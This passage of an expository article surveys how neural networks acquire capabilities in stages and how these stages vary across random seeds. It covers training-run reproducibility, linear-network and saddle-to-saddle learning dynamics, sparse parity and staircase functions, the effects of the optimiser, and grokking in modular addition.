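# Stages and run-to-run variation in how neural networks acquire a capability

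## Training runs, seeds and stages

Neural networks often acquire a capability in stages. A network may do no better than chance at a task for much of its training, then become good at it within a small fraction of the total training time. If someone trains the same network again on the same data, changing only the random numbers used in training, the improvement may come earlier or later or follow different intermediate steps, and in some runs it does not come at all. An explanation of how a network learned something may therefore hold only for the run that was studied.

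### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A small language model has millions of them, and a large one has billions. A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The weights start out random, so these probabilities are uninformative at first. Training compares them with the token that actually came next, and the loss measures the error. For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right token. Trott also calls this surprisal in *How a model got its weights*. A probability of 0.01 for the right token gives a loss of 4.6, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.7.

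The training program works in steps. At each step it takes a batch of examples, computes the average loss on them, and computes the gradient, which tells for every weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It then moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ)

Here θₜ is all the weights at step t, Bₜ is the batch, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Optimisers used in practice refine this rule but keep its basic form. A run is the full series of these steps, from the starting weights to the end of training. The program can save copies of the weights during a run, called checkpoints, and most of what researchers know about stages comes from testing successive checkpoints.

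Most language models are transformers, which consist of layers, each with several attention heads. For each token in a text, a head spreads a fixed amount of attention over other tokens and carries information from them to the current position. Some heads specialise. Trott describes heads in a very small model that attend from an ambiguous word to the word that settles its meaning. In "She liked the marinated lamb", for example, "marinated" shows that the lamb is meat. The heads' attention patterns changed at about the time the model began to tell the meanings apart. To test whether the heads mattered, Trott and a co-author disabled them (an ablation) at each checkpoint, which reduced performance but did not eliminate it.

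The loss averages over tokens of every kind and can fall a little at almost every step, while a task score counts right answers. Suppose a model's probability for the right option in a two-way question climbs from 0.1 to 0.4 over ten thousand steps and reaches 0.6 a thousand steps later. The loss on that question falls throughout, but the score stays at zero until the probability passes 0.5, then jumps to one. Conversely, a network can learn a skill abruptly while the overall loss curve stays smooth, because the tokens for which the skill matters are a small part of the average.

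### What a seed fixes and what it does not

A computer generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a chosen number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same series. In a training run, the seed mainly determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Depending on the method, it also determines things such as how the program randomly distorts training images, or which parts of the network it switches off at a given step to prevent over-reliance on them.

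Two runs with the same seed can still diverge because of the hardware. Computers round numbers after each addition, so the sum of a long list depends slightly on the order of the additions. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) gives this as the basic reason parallel computation is hard to repeat exactly, since a graphics processor (GPU) splits a sum into parts and combines them in an order that can vary. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports 1,000 trained models that a single user could not reproduce on a single machine. The seed does not control this effect. A user can often switch it off, which slows the computation, but *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) points out that this works only within one type of GPU. An H100 and a V100 may still give models with similar accuracy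 but different predictions.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that errors in the last decimal place can affect the results of training. They trained a small image classifier 100 times for each source of randomness, holding the other sources constant. The standard deviation of the final accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the starting weights varied, 0.25 when only the data order varied, and 0.22 when only the low-level GPU arithmetic varied. They then changed a single weight by the smallest amount that the number format allows. After three passes through the data, the altered network had an accuracy of 41.27%, against 30.85% for the original. At the end of training, the accuracies were 90.12% and 90.0%. This is only one pair of runs, and the early gap was measured while the learning rate was still rising, but it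 shows that two runs can differ widely partway through training and still finish with nearly the same accuracy.

It is less clear how long this sensitivity lasts. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network partway through training, disturbed one copy, and trained both copies on with otherwise identical randomness. Changing a single weight early in training reliably made the copies diverge, but the effect faded quickly later on. Summers and Dinneen, however, found almost the full spread of final accuracies even when they introduced randomness only after 50 of 500 passes through the data. The two results can both be right because the experiments differ. Kwok and colleagues applied one disturbance and tested, among other things, whether the loss rises along a straight line between the two sets of final weights. Summers and Dinneen continued the randomness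 until the end of training and measured accuracy.

Nondeterministic GPU arithmetic matters little for comparisons between seeds, since those runs diverge anyway. But it is an obstacle for someone who wants to replay a run and save more checkpoints around a transition, because the replay may not go through the transition at the same step.

### Four ways in which runs differ

Runs can differ in when they acquire a capability. To compare times, researchers need a stated criterion, such as 90% accuracy. A run's point of emergence is the first checkpoint that meets it. Runs can also take different routes. One may pass through an intermediate stage that another skips, or fall back from a stage it had reached. Some runs may not acquire the capability at all. Results are bimodal if many runs end either with the capability or clearly without it, and few end in between. Two runs can also reach the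 same score with different internal solutions. In *Position* (2026), an argument for studying training as a process, Biderman, Khan and colleagues cite work in which the heads most responsible for telling word senses apart were in different layers from seed to seed.

These kinds of variation are hard to separate in practice. If a run lacks a capability at its last checkpoint, only more training can show whether it would have acquired the capability later. A run that takes a less direct route usually takes longer, so a difference in route also appears as a difference in timing. Whether two runs have found the same solution depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. Biderman and colleagues describe a study of language-model circuits (sets of components that together perform some task) in which the general mechanism stayed the same across checkpoints and model sizes while the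 individual components kept changing.

Each kind of variation also requires different evidence. The final checkpoints of many runs are enough to show how often a capability appears. Studying its timing and route requires many checkpoints per run, and identifying internal solutions requires analyzing the network's internal workings. Biderman and colleagues note that researchers who average over seeds have already decided to treat all of this variation as noise.

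### Two meanings of "emergence"

The word "emergence" covers two different observations. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The horizontal axis is model size, so each point on the curve is a different network. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) use the word interchangeably with "breakthrough" and "phase transition" for a sudden change within one network during training.

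A jump in ability as models get larger does not imply a jump during training, or vice versa. An ability could develop gradually in every network that acquires it and still be missing from all networks below a certain size. Sometimes both jumps occur together. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) compared models of several sizes in *Pythia*. After about 65,000 training steps, the accuracy of the larger models (2.8 billion weights and up) began to depend on how often the terms in a question had occurred in the training text. Smaller models showed little of this dependence at any point in training. For both kinds of emergence, the metric may produce the apparent jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, leaves open whether an ability counts as emergent if it looks abrupt under a right-or-wrong score but gradual under a finer one.

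### What would make a stage real

Chen and colleagues locate a sudden change with a simple formula. For a measure f and an interval Δ, the break is the step t at which

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

is largest, that is, where the curve bends upward most sharply. The formula is handy, but it returns a step for any curve whatever, including a smooth one. It can say where a stage begins once there is reason to believe in the stage. That reason has to come from elsewhere: the change should show in several independent measures, it should recur in new runs, and it should respond to intervention.

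The same study comes close to meeting all of these demands. Chen and colleagues trained BERT, a model that learns to fill in hidden words, with three seeds. In each run the loss fell steeply over a stretch of 20,000 to 30,000 steps. As the drop began, some attention heads abruptly started to link words that belong together grammatically, such as an adjective and its noun. A little later, there was a break in the model's score on BLiMP, which tests whether the model gives the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability. Both breaks remained when the researchers replaced right-or-wrong scores with continuous ones. When they added a penalty to the loss that discouraged heads from attending to grammatical neighbours, neither break clearly appeared, and the model did not develop the more complex grammatical abilities.

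This is stronger evidence than an ablation on a finished network, which shows only that the network uses a component now, not that it needed the component to learn. But a penalty on attention may disturb more than the structure it targets, and Chen and colleagues found signs of this. Suppressing the structure for only the first 3,000 steps improved the model for a while, apparently because the structure competes with some other useful strategy.

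Other reported stages meet fewer of the demands. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) finds, across five seeds, that several statistics of the model's words shift in the same period while the loss stays smooth. This is good evidence that the shift recurs, but the statistics all describe the model's output, so they are less independent of each other than, say, a score and a property of the weights. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) identifies five stages, ending in a collapse in accuracy, in one run of a network that learns addition modulo a fixed number. Only one or two of four further runs with other seeds collapsed late in training; the rest kept the capability or recovered it. The collapse does occur in some runs, but on this evidence it is not a stage that such networks generally go through.

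### The Pythia models and PolyPythias

Researchers need many runs with many checkpoints to test for recurrence, and for language models the main public source is Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI. As first published in April 2023, it had eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. Biderman and colleagues trained all of them on the Pile, a large collection of English text, in the same order. Each step processes 2,097,152 tokens, so a run of 143,000 steps processes about 300 billion. Each run has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps after that. Later in training, a transition that takes less than 1,000 steps can therefore fall between two neighbouring checkpoints.

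The original suite had one run per size. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) added nine more for each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights), making ten seeds per size and fifty runs in all. The two smallest sizes were not among the original eight; EleutherAI added them to the family later. A new seed changes the starting weights. It also changes the contents of the batches, because the software shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so each run trains on sequences that no other run contains. *PolyPythias* states explicitly that the seeds do not share one data order, although Trott's article describes them as doing so. When two of these runs differ, one therefore cannot tell from the comparison alone whether the starting weights or the data made the difference.

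Other groups have built suites with several seeds. MultiBERTs repeats the training of BERT, Open-GPT2 repeats the training of the early language model GPT-2, and a further set of runs uses the design of Meta's Llama 2. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), Michaelov, Levy and Bergen released Parc, a suite in which models with three different architectures are trained on the same data in the same order.

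| Suite | Model sizes (weights) | Runs | Checkpoints per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | one size | 25 | final only; 28 intermediate ones for 5 runs |
| Open-GPT2 | 124M and 355M | 10 | about 600 |
| Llama 2 runs | 7B | 10 | 21, not public |
| Parc | 130M to 169M | 18 | 73 |
| PolyPythias | 14M to 410M | 50 | 154 |

*DataDecide* (2025) includes models with up to 1 billion weights and more than 30,000 checkpoints, but its main purpose is to compare 25 collections of training text.

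Single runs were the norm before these suites, and for larger models they still are. The main reason is that ten seeds take ten times the computing. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) calls replication with independent seeds uncommon in comparisons of pretraining methods, and cites recent comparisons at 1 to 8 billion weights that used one run per method. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) also reports mostly single runs, because computing power was limited. It adds two seeds for its most important configuration, at 3 billion weights. Most results there keep their direction across the three seeds, but an improvement in verbatim recall appears in two and reverses in the third. Habit also plays a part. According to *Position*, most studies of circuits examine one model, and often one checkpoint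 of it.

Van der Wal and colleagues say they limited their models to 410 million weights because of computing costs. That is about a thirtieth the size of the largest Pythia model, which is small compared with current commercial systems. The limit also restricts which capabilities researchers can study with the suite. On several of the harder benchmarks, including tests of logical reasoning and science questions, all the PolyPythias models score at chance throughout training, so researchers can't use them to study when those capabilities emerge.

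## Why learning stalls and then jumps

Performance can plateau and then jump even though gradient descent changes the weights only slightly at each step. This happens even in a network so simple that its equations have an exact solution.

### Two weights that multiply each other

In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) solved the equations for learning in a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear functions. The network multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₁ and the result by a second matrix W₂, so its output is W₂W₁x. A single matrix could compute anything this network can, but it would learn differently.

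The training data contain patterns, each of which links a direction in the inputs to a direction in the outputs. In a list of the properties of living things, a strong pattern might separate plants from animals and a weaker one birds from fish. The strength s of a pattern measures how closely its input and output go together in the data. (Formally, the patterns and their strengths are the singular vectors and singular values of the correlation matrix between inputs and outputs.) Let a be the weight that carries a pattern from the input to the hidden layer, and b the weight that carries it on to the output. The network then reproduces the pattern with strength u = ab, and the pattern contributes ½(s − ab)² to the loss. Under gradient descent with a small learning rate, the two weights follow

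τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

where t counts passes through the training data and τ is one divided by the learning rate. The rate at which a changes is proportional to b, and vice versa. When both are close to zero, neither moves much, even though the error s − ab is large.

If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and by the product rule u follows

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The factor u keeps growth slow at the start, and the factor s − u slows it again near the end. In between, u rises along an S-shaped curve. From a starting value u₀, it reaches half its final height at

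t = (τ/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

For comparison, a network with a single weight w would follow τ dw/dt = s − w, so it would learn fastest at the beginning and have no plateau.

The starting value changes the length of the plateau but not the steepness of the rise. For s = 1, u takes 2.2τ to climb from 10% to 90% of its final value, whether it started at a thousandth or a millionth. It reaches 10% after 2.35τ when it starts at a thousandth and after 5.81τ when it starts at a millionth. On a plot of the whole run, the same rise looks more like a sudden jump when the starting value is smaller.

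The solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the loss is the squared error, every step uses all the data, and the learning rate is small enough to treat training as continuous. It also assumes that the starting weights are small and balanced (a = b), and that each pattern has its own path through the hidden layer, so that patterns do not interfere with each other. Random starting weights don't quite satisfy the last two conditions, so Saxe and colleagues also simulated training 100 times from small random weights, on data they generated from a branching tree. Competition between patterns delayed learning somewhat, but the formula remained a reasonable approximation. It also roughly fitted a network with a nonlinear function (tanh, which flattens out for large inputs), though they warn that this probably depends on the task.

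### What a different seed would change

The formula gives the following times for patterns of different strengths.

| Target strength s | Starting strength u₀ | Half height at |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001 | 1.33τ |
| 1.1 | 0.001 | 3.18τ |
| 1 | 0.001 | 3.45τ |
| 1.1 | 0.0001 | 4.23τ |

If two patterns have equal starting strengths, the network always learns the stronger one first. But if the pattern with s = 1.1 starts ten times weaker, it falls behind the pattern with s = 1. For the pattern with s = 3 to be delayed that far, reaching half height only at 3.45τ, its starting strength would have to be about 0.000000003. Changing the seed can therefore swap the order of two patterns of nearly equal strength while leaving widely separated ones in order.

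A tenfold difference between seeds is large, though, because a pattern's starting strength is a sum over all hidden units, and in a wide network the chance differences partly cancel. With 100 hidden units and independent Gaussian weights of the same size in both layers, the standard deviation of the starting strength is about 14% of its mean. For s = 1, a change of one standard deviation moves the half-height time by about 0.07τ, whereas the half-height times for s = 1.1 and s = 1 are 0.27τ apart. Those two patterns would rarely be learned in reverse order, but patterns with s = 1.02 and s = 1 often would.

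A swap would also be hard to see in the loss. The network learns two patterns with s = 1 and s = 1.1 over largely the same period, so the total loss shows one drop, whichever pattern it learns first. A researcher would have to measure each pattern separately to find the order. With s = 3 and s = 1, the loss drops twice, and the first drop removes nine-tenths of the loss. If a data set contains thousands of patterns with closely spaced strengths, their S-curves add up to a smooth loss curve, even though the network learns each pattern in a fairly short time.

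### Saddle points

The point a = b = 0 is a saddle point of the loss. The gradient there is zero, but the loss falls if a and b grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs. A network that starts exactly at the saddle never moves. If it starts slightly to one side, its distance from the saddle grows by a constant factor per unit of time, so a network that starts very close takes a long time to move noticeably away.

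Other saddles lie at points where the network has learned some patterns but not others. Saxe and colleagues note that in their linear network, every point where the gradient vanishes is either a saddle or a best possible solution. A plateau in such a network eventually ends, though it can last longer than the researcher is willing to train.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, ICLR 2026) extends this picture to nonlinear networks. It describes a layer as a sum of units, which can be hidden neurons, convolutional kernels (small filters applied at every position of an image) or attention heads. Suppose a network with one unit is at its best possible solution, and a second unit is added with all its weights set to zero. If a unit with zero weights outputs zero, the wider network computes the same function and its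 gradient is still zero. But changing the weights can now usually lower the loss, because the second unit could handle part of the task, so the narrow network's best solution becomes a saddle for the wider one.

Training can approach such a saddle because some relations between weights persist once they hold. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and act as one unit. For ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, the same is true if their weights are proportional. A large network whose weights nearly satisfy such relations therefore behaves for a while like a smaller network, descending towards the smaller network's best solution and slowing down near it. During this plateau, another unit slowly grows or begins to differ from the others, until the loss drops and the network reaches the best solution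 with one more effective unit. When this sequence repeats, it is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

Each stage thus needs more units than the last. With each stage, the matrix that a linear network computes gains rank (the number of independent patterns in it), the function that a ReLU network computes gains kinks, and an attention model uses more heads.

### Which units grow first, and why

Zhang and colleagues find that the order of learning has different causes in two kinds of model. In linear networks, the order depends on the data. All units begin to align with the strongest pattern in the data, and the network learns weaker patterns later. In simplified attention without the usual softmax function, which head grows first depends on the starting weights.

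The equation v' = v², where v' is the rate of change of v, illustrates the second case. Suppose one unit starts at 0.01 and another at 0.008. When the first reaches 1, the second is still at about 0.04. Under v' = v, which resembles the early growth in a linear network, the second would be at 0.8 by then, because their ratio stays constant. Small differences between starting weights therefore matter far more in the attention model. The seed sets those differences, so it can determine which head does a job even when every seed leads to the same sequence of functions.

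Zhang and colleagues used simulations to test predictions from this distinction. Making all patterns equally strong removed every plateau but the first in linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in the attention model. Adding units had little effect on linear networks, while adding heads shortened the attention model's plateaus, because with more random starting values, the largest ones are closer together.

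Deep networks of all these kinds have the fixed points and the persistent relations between weights. The analysis of how training moves between the fixed points covers only two-layer networks and a vanishingly small learning rate, and it gives details only for units whose response is linear or quadratic in their own weights. ReLU networks and several deep networks behaved the same way in simulations, but Zhang and colleagues offer only a conjecture for deep networks in general. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) also describes establishing saddle-to-saddle dynamics for the whole of training as an open problem, especially in deeper networks.

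The starting weights must also lie close to a configuration that acts like a small network, which in practice usually means that they are small. As the starting scale increases, the plateaus gradually shorten, and large random weights generally produce no saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Large weights can still produce plateaus if they have low rank, but the loss then falls immediately and the plateaus come later.

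Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so the network begins like a linear one, but the relations that would keep it acting like a smaller network do not persist. The good fit that Saxe and colleagues found for their tanh network may therefore be partly due to their task.

### Simplicity bias

Researchers call the tendency to learn simple functions before complicated ones a simplicity bias. The term can also refer to a bias in which functions an architecture tends to compute when its weights are random. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) separates work on this second bias from work on how learning proceeds. It cites research which found that, among the functions that fit the training data, the ones random weights favour are roughly the ones training tends to find.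 This bias concerns the end of a run, so it could exist even if learning had no stages.

Learning a simple pattern first can also prevent a network from ever learning a complicated one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments in which a simple feature and several complicated ones were each enough to classify every example. The trained networks used only the simple feature. Scrambling it reduced their accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the complicated ones had no effect. This is probably because a feature that already classifies all the training examples leaves very little error for the others to reduce.

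### Sparse parity, or learning by search

In the linear network, every pattern contributes its own part of the loss, and learning is slow only because the weights are small. Other tasks are hard because a partly correct solution scores no better than a wrong one. The standard example is sparse parity, where the input is n random numbers, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of k of them. The network has to discover which k.

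If n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples of positions. The product of the values at any wrong set of positions is uncorrelated with the answer, so a guess with two of the three positions right gives the correct answer half the time, the same as a guess with none right. Accuracy and loss therefore don't show whether a guess is close.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained fifteen network configurations on tasks whose inputs had up to 30 positions, of which up to 4 affected the answer. With the best learning rate, every configuration reached perfect accuracy in at least a fifth of its 25 trials. Most configurations went through a long stretch without visible progress, and then their error fell rapidly. But in two-layer networks with 100 or 1,000 hidden units that raise their input to the k-th power, the error fell from the start.

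Barak and colleagues reject the idea that these networks search at random until they find the right positions. A random search's first success is most likely to come on the first try and less likely to come on each later one, but in a million trials none of the networks succeeded near the start. Making a network wider also brought diminishing returns, whereas a random search should benefit from many parallel attempts. Runs with the same starting weights but different samples of data converged at similar times, while runs with different starting weights converged at widely different times. A random search through the data would have produced the opposite result. For this task, then, the part of the seed that sets the starting weights matters much more than the part that sets the data. In the PolyPythias runs, the two effects cannot be separated.

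Barak and colleagues found an explanation in the gradient, which they calculated for a simple neuron whose weights all start at 1, averaging over all possible inputs. The gradient is larger for the positions that matter than for the others, and they call the difference a Fourier gap. Ignoring constants, its size is n^(−(k−1)/2) for a relevant position and n^(−(k+1)/2) for an irrelevant one. With n = 100 positions, k = 4 of them relevant, that is about 0.001 against 0.00001. The noise in a batch of ordinary size is much larger than this difference, and detecting the difference in one step would take on the order of a million examples. But over many training steps, the noise partly cancels while the small push towards the right positions adds up.

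Barak and colleagues showed this progress by measuring the largest change in any one weight from its starting value. This change grew steadily while accuracy stayed at chance, and it behaved differently when they trained a network on random answers. They call such a quantity a progress measure, meaning that it depends on the current weights and helps predict when the network will succeed. They also found that the Fourier gap stayed large during training and tended to grow.

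They proved that a plateau must occur in an idealised network that multiplies k sums, each over its own block of n′ positions. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights, which is the same feedback as in the linear network but with more factors. The network spends almost the whole run at chance, although its weights grow throughout. For k of at least 3, the fraction of training time that remains after the error drops below 49% is at most of order (n′)^(1−k/2). With k = 4 and n′ = 100, this bound is about 1%, again ignoring constants.

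### Staircases

A small change to the target can remove most of the wait. Compare two functions of four unknown positions among d:

z₁z₂z₃z₄

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄

The first function is a parity, and the second adds three simpler terms to it. In the second, a network can detect z₁ because z₁ alone correlates with the answer. Once the network responds to z₁, the term z₁z₂ makes the second position easy to find, and each longer term does the same for the next position. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021) described functions of this type in *The staircase property* and proved that a form of layer-by-layer training learns them efficiently.

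Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, turned the idea into a measure called the leap. A function's leap is the largest number of new positions that any term adds to those already found, when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. It is 4 for the parity above and 1 for the staircase. They conjecture that a function with leap L takes about d^(L−1) steps to learn, or about d steps if L is 1. With d = 100, the staircase would need on the order of a hundred steps and the bare parity on the order of a million. Adding just one intermediate term, z₁z₂, to the parity reduces the leap to 2, so the number of steps would again grow roughly in proportion to d.

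In a simulation with d = 100, Abbe and colleagues used a target with terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 factors, each containing all the factors of the one before. The network learned the terms in that order, with a plateau before each drop in the error. During each plateau, the network is searching for the next group of positions, and the error starts to drop once it has found them.

A staircase limits how much the random seed can change the order of learning. Two unrelated patterns of similar strength can be learned in either order, but a network that needs z₁ to find z₂ will learn z₁ first in every run. How long the network takes to learn a pattern also depends on what else the data contain. A capability may appear abruptly because the training data offer few intermediate steps towards it. An attention pattern that is useless until it picks out the right token might be such a bottleneck.

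The proof covers much less than the conjecture. It assumes Gaussian inputs and a two-layer network trained one layer at a time on fresh examples, with an extra operation that keeps the weights within bounds. Abbe and colleagues prove saddle-to-saddle movement only for cases in which each leap is larger than the one before. Their simulation worked without training the layers separately or bounding the weights.

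### Adaptive optimisers and large networks

Most of these results are for plain gradient descent, where a small gradient means a small step. Transformers are normally trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. A weight with a tiny but consistent gradient can therefore move about as fast as any other, which removes the main cause of the plateau in the linear network.

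Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, uses only the sign of each gradient, so every weight moves at the same constant speed. If a and b start equal and each grows by 1 per unit of time, then u = (√u₀ + t)². For s = 1.1, u reaches half height at 0.71 with u₀ = 0.001, and at 0.73 if u₀ is ten times smaller, a delay of 3% compared with 33% under gradient descent. The pattern with s = 1 reaches half height at 0.68, before the stronger one, which reverses the order seen under gradient descent. In this small model, changing the optimiser also removes the long plateau and most of the influence of the starting strength.

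Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026) prove in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* that sign descent escapes saddle points faster than gradient descent in a related class of simple networks. When they fine-tuned existing networks (trained them further), Adam could escape saddle points, but plain gradient descent with a small learning rate could not.

The newer optimiser Muon adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that the update's singular values are all about equal. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, list the language model DeepSeek-V4 among the systems trained with it. They show that a linear network trained with a simplified Muon learns all its patterns at the same speed and finishes the weakest first. In linear attention, the simplified Muon trains all heads at once, whereas gradient descent trains them one by one.

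They also found a task on which Muon generalized worse than gradient descent. They trained small transformers to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, then tested them on steps of −2. The transformer trained with gradient descent did almost as well on the new step as on the step of 2. The one trained with Muon did poorly, apparently because it had learned the steps more separately.

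The evidence on whether Adam weakens simplicity bias is mixed. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) finds that it does. On artificial data, two-layer ReLU networks trained with gradient descent learned a straight boundary between two classes, while those trained with Adam learned a curved boundary that was closer to the best possible one. But *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* reports the same extreme reliance on the simplest feature across several optimisers. These findings don't necessarily contradict each other, because the studies used different data and a bias can weaken without disappearing.

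Results on sparse parity suggest that some plateaus persist when the optimiser changes. Barak and colleagues trained their transformers with Adam, and they name only two exceptions to the long plateau, the wide networks described above. Noise would explain this, because an optimiser that enlarges a weak gradient also enlarges the noise in it, and the network still has to see enough examples for the right positions to stand out. Adaptive optimisers should therefore shorten plateaus caused by small weights more than those caused by a lack of usable signal. Nobody has shown which kind is more common in large language models.

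A direct test would be to train the same large model once with plain gradient descent and once with an adaptive optimiser, and compare the stages. This is not yet possible because plain gradient descent is too unstable at that scale, as Dragutinović and colleagues point out.

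## Modular addition: the stages of one run and the algorithms of many

Much of the detailed work on learning in stages uses modular addition, which people know from reading a clock. In addition modulo 12, 10 + 3 is 1, because only the remainder after division by 12 counts. The number 12 is the modulus. There are few possible questions, so researchers can test a network on all of them, and a network that solves the task can be small enough to analyze in detail.

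### Grokking

A network can answer every training example correctly while doing no better than chance on new examples, and then learn to answer the new ones long afterwards. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported this in *Grokking*, using small data sets that they generated by rules, and called it grokking. They also found that networks needed more training to generalise when the data set was smaller. The training loss is already low during the delay, unlike in the plateaus of linear networks and parity.

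Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing. Each training step was one epoch, or full pass through the training pairs. They used AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Training accuracy soon reached 100%, but test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%.

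### How the network adds

The trained network places numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. In addition modulo 7, for example, the number t has an angle of t × 360°/7, which puts 5 at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The two angles add up to 462.9°, or one full turn plus 102.9°. That is the angle of 2, the remainder when 5 + 4 is divided by 7.

The network represents each number t by cos(wt) and sin(wt). Here w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. To add two angles, the network uses a trigonometric identity:

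cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

For 5 and 4, this gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, the cosine of 102.9°. A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores each candidate answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only if c is correct.

With one frequency, some wrong answers score almost as well. Modulo 113, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14. At frequency 35 it scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The same thing happens modulo 7:

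| Distance from the right answer | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of cosines at these frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing these frequencies from the output reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others lowered the loss by 70%.

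### Restricted loss, excluded loss and the three stages

Nanda and colleagues turned these two removals into progress measures. Both measures start by using a Fourier transform to write the network's scores for all pairs of inputs as a sum of waves.

The restricted loss is the loss when only a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies are kept. It measures how well the addition circuit would do by itself. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed. Memorised answers should be spread over all frequencies, so removing a few does little harm while the network relies on memorisation. The excluded loss rises as the network comes to rely on the circuit.

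| Stage | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The sum of the squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues therefore think that weight decay drives both stages. Once the circuit can fit the training pairs with smaller weights than memorisation requires, shrinking the memorised part barely raises the training loss.

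### Why test accuracy rises so late

During circuit formation, the circuit and memorisation both contribute to the network's scores. Both favour the right answer on training pairs, but on new pairs the memorised contribution is noise. Suppose that, on a new pair, the circuit puts the right answer 2 points ahead of some wrong answer, while the noise puts the wrong one 5 points ahead, so the network gets the pair wrong. If the circuit's lead grows steadily to 6 and the noise shrinks to 4, the network gets it right. Many pairs change from wrong to right at around the same time because they all depend on the same circuit.

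Nanda and colleagues tested the network during training with its output restricted to the key frequencies. This improved its accuracy, so the circuit could already generalise before the network had removed the noise. The jump in test accuracy came at the end of a process that had lasted thousands of epochs.

Still, the way accuracy is measured explains only part of the jump. The restricted loss bends when grokking begins. The network had been changing all along, but it changes faster during cleanup, when its weights quickly become concentrated on a few frequencies.

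These measures also depend on hindsight. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers typically derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Barak and colleagues, by contrast, could measure progress on parity from how far the weights had moved. Nanda and colleagues suggest computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 distinct frequencies and taking the largest value. This removes the need to know which frequencies the network will end up using, but still requires knowing that frequencies matter for this task. They also say that they cannot predict when the transition will come.

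*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) tries to explain why training finds these frequencies by deriving them from statistics of the training data. It argues that a circuit's ability to add does not explain why gradient descent would build it, and that earlier theory assumed frequencies were relevant.

### How far the stages depend on the set-up

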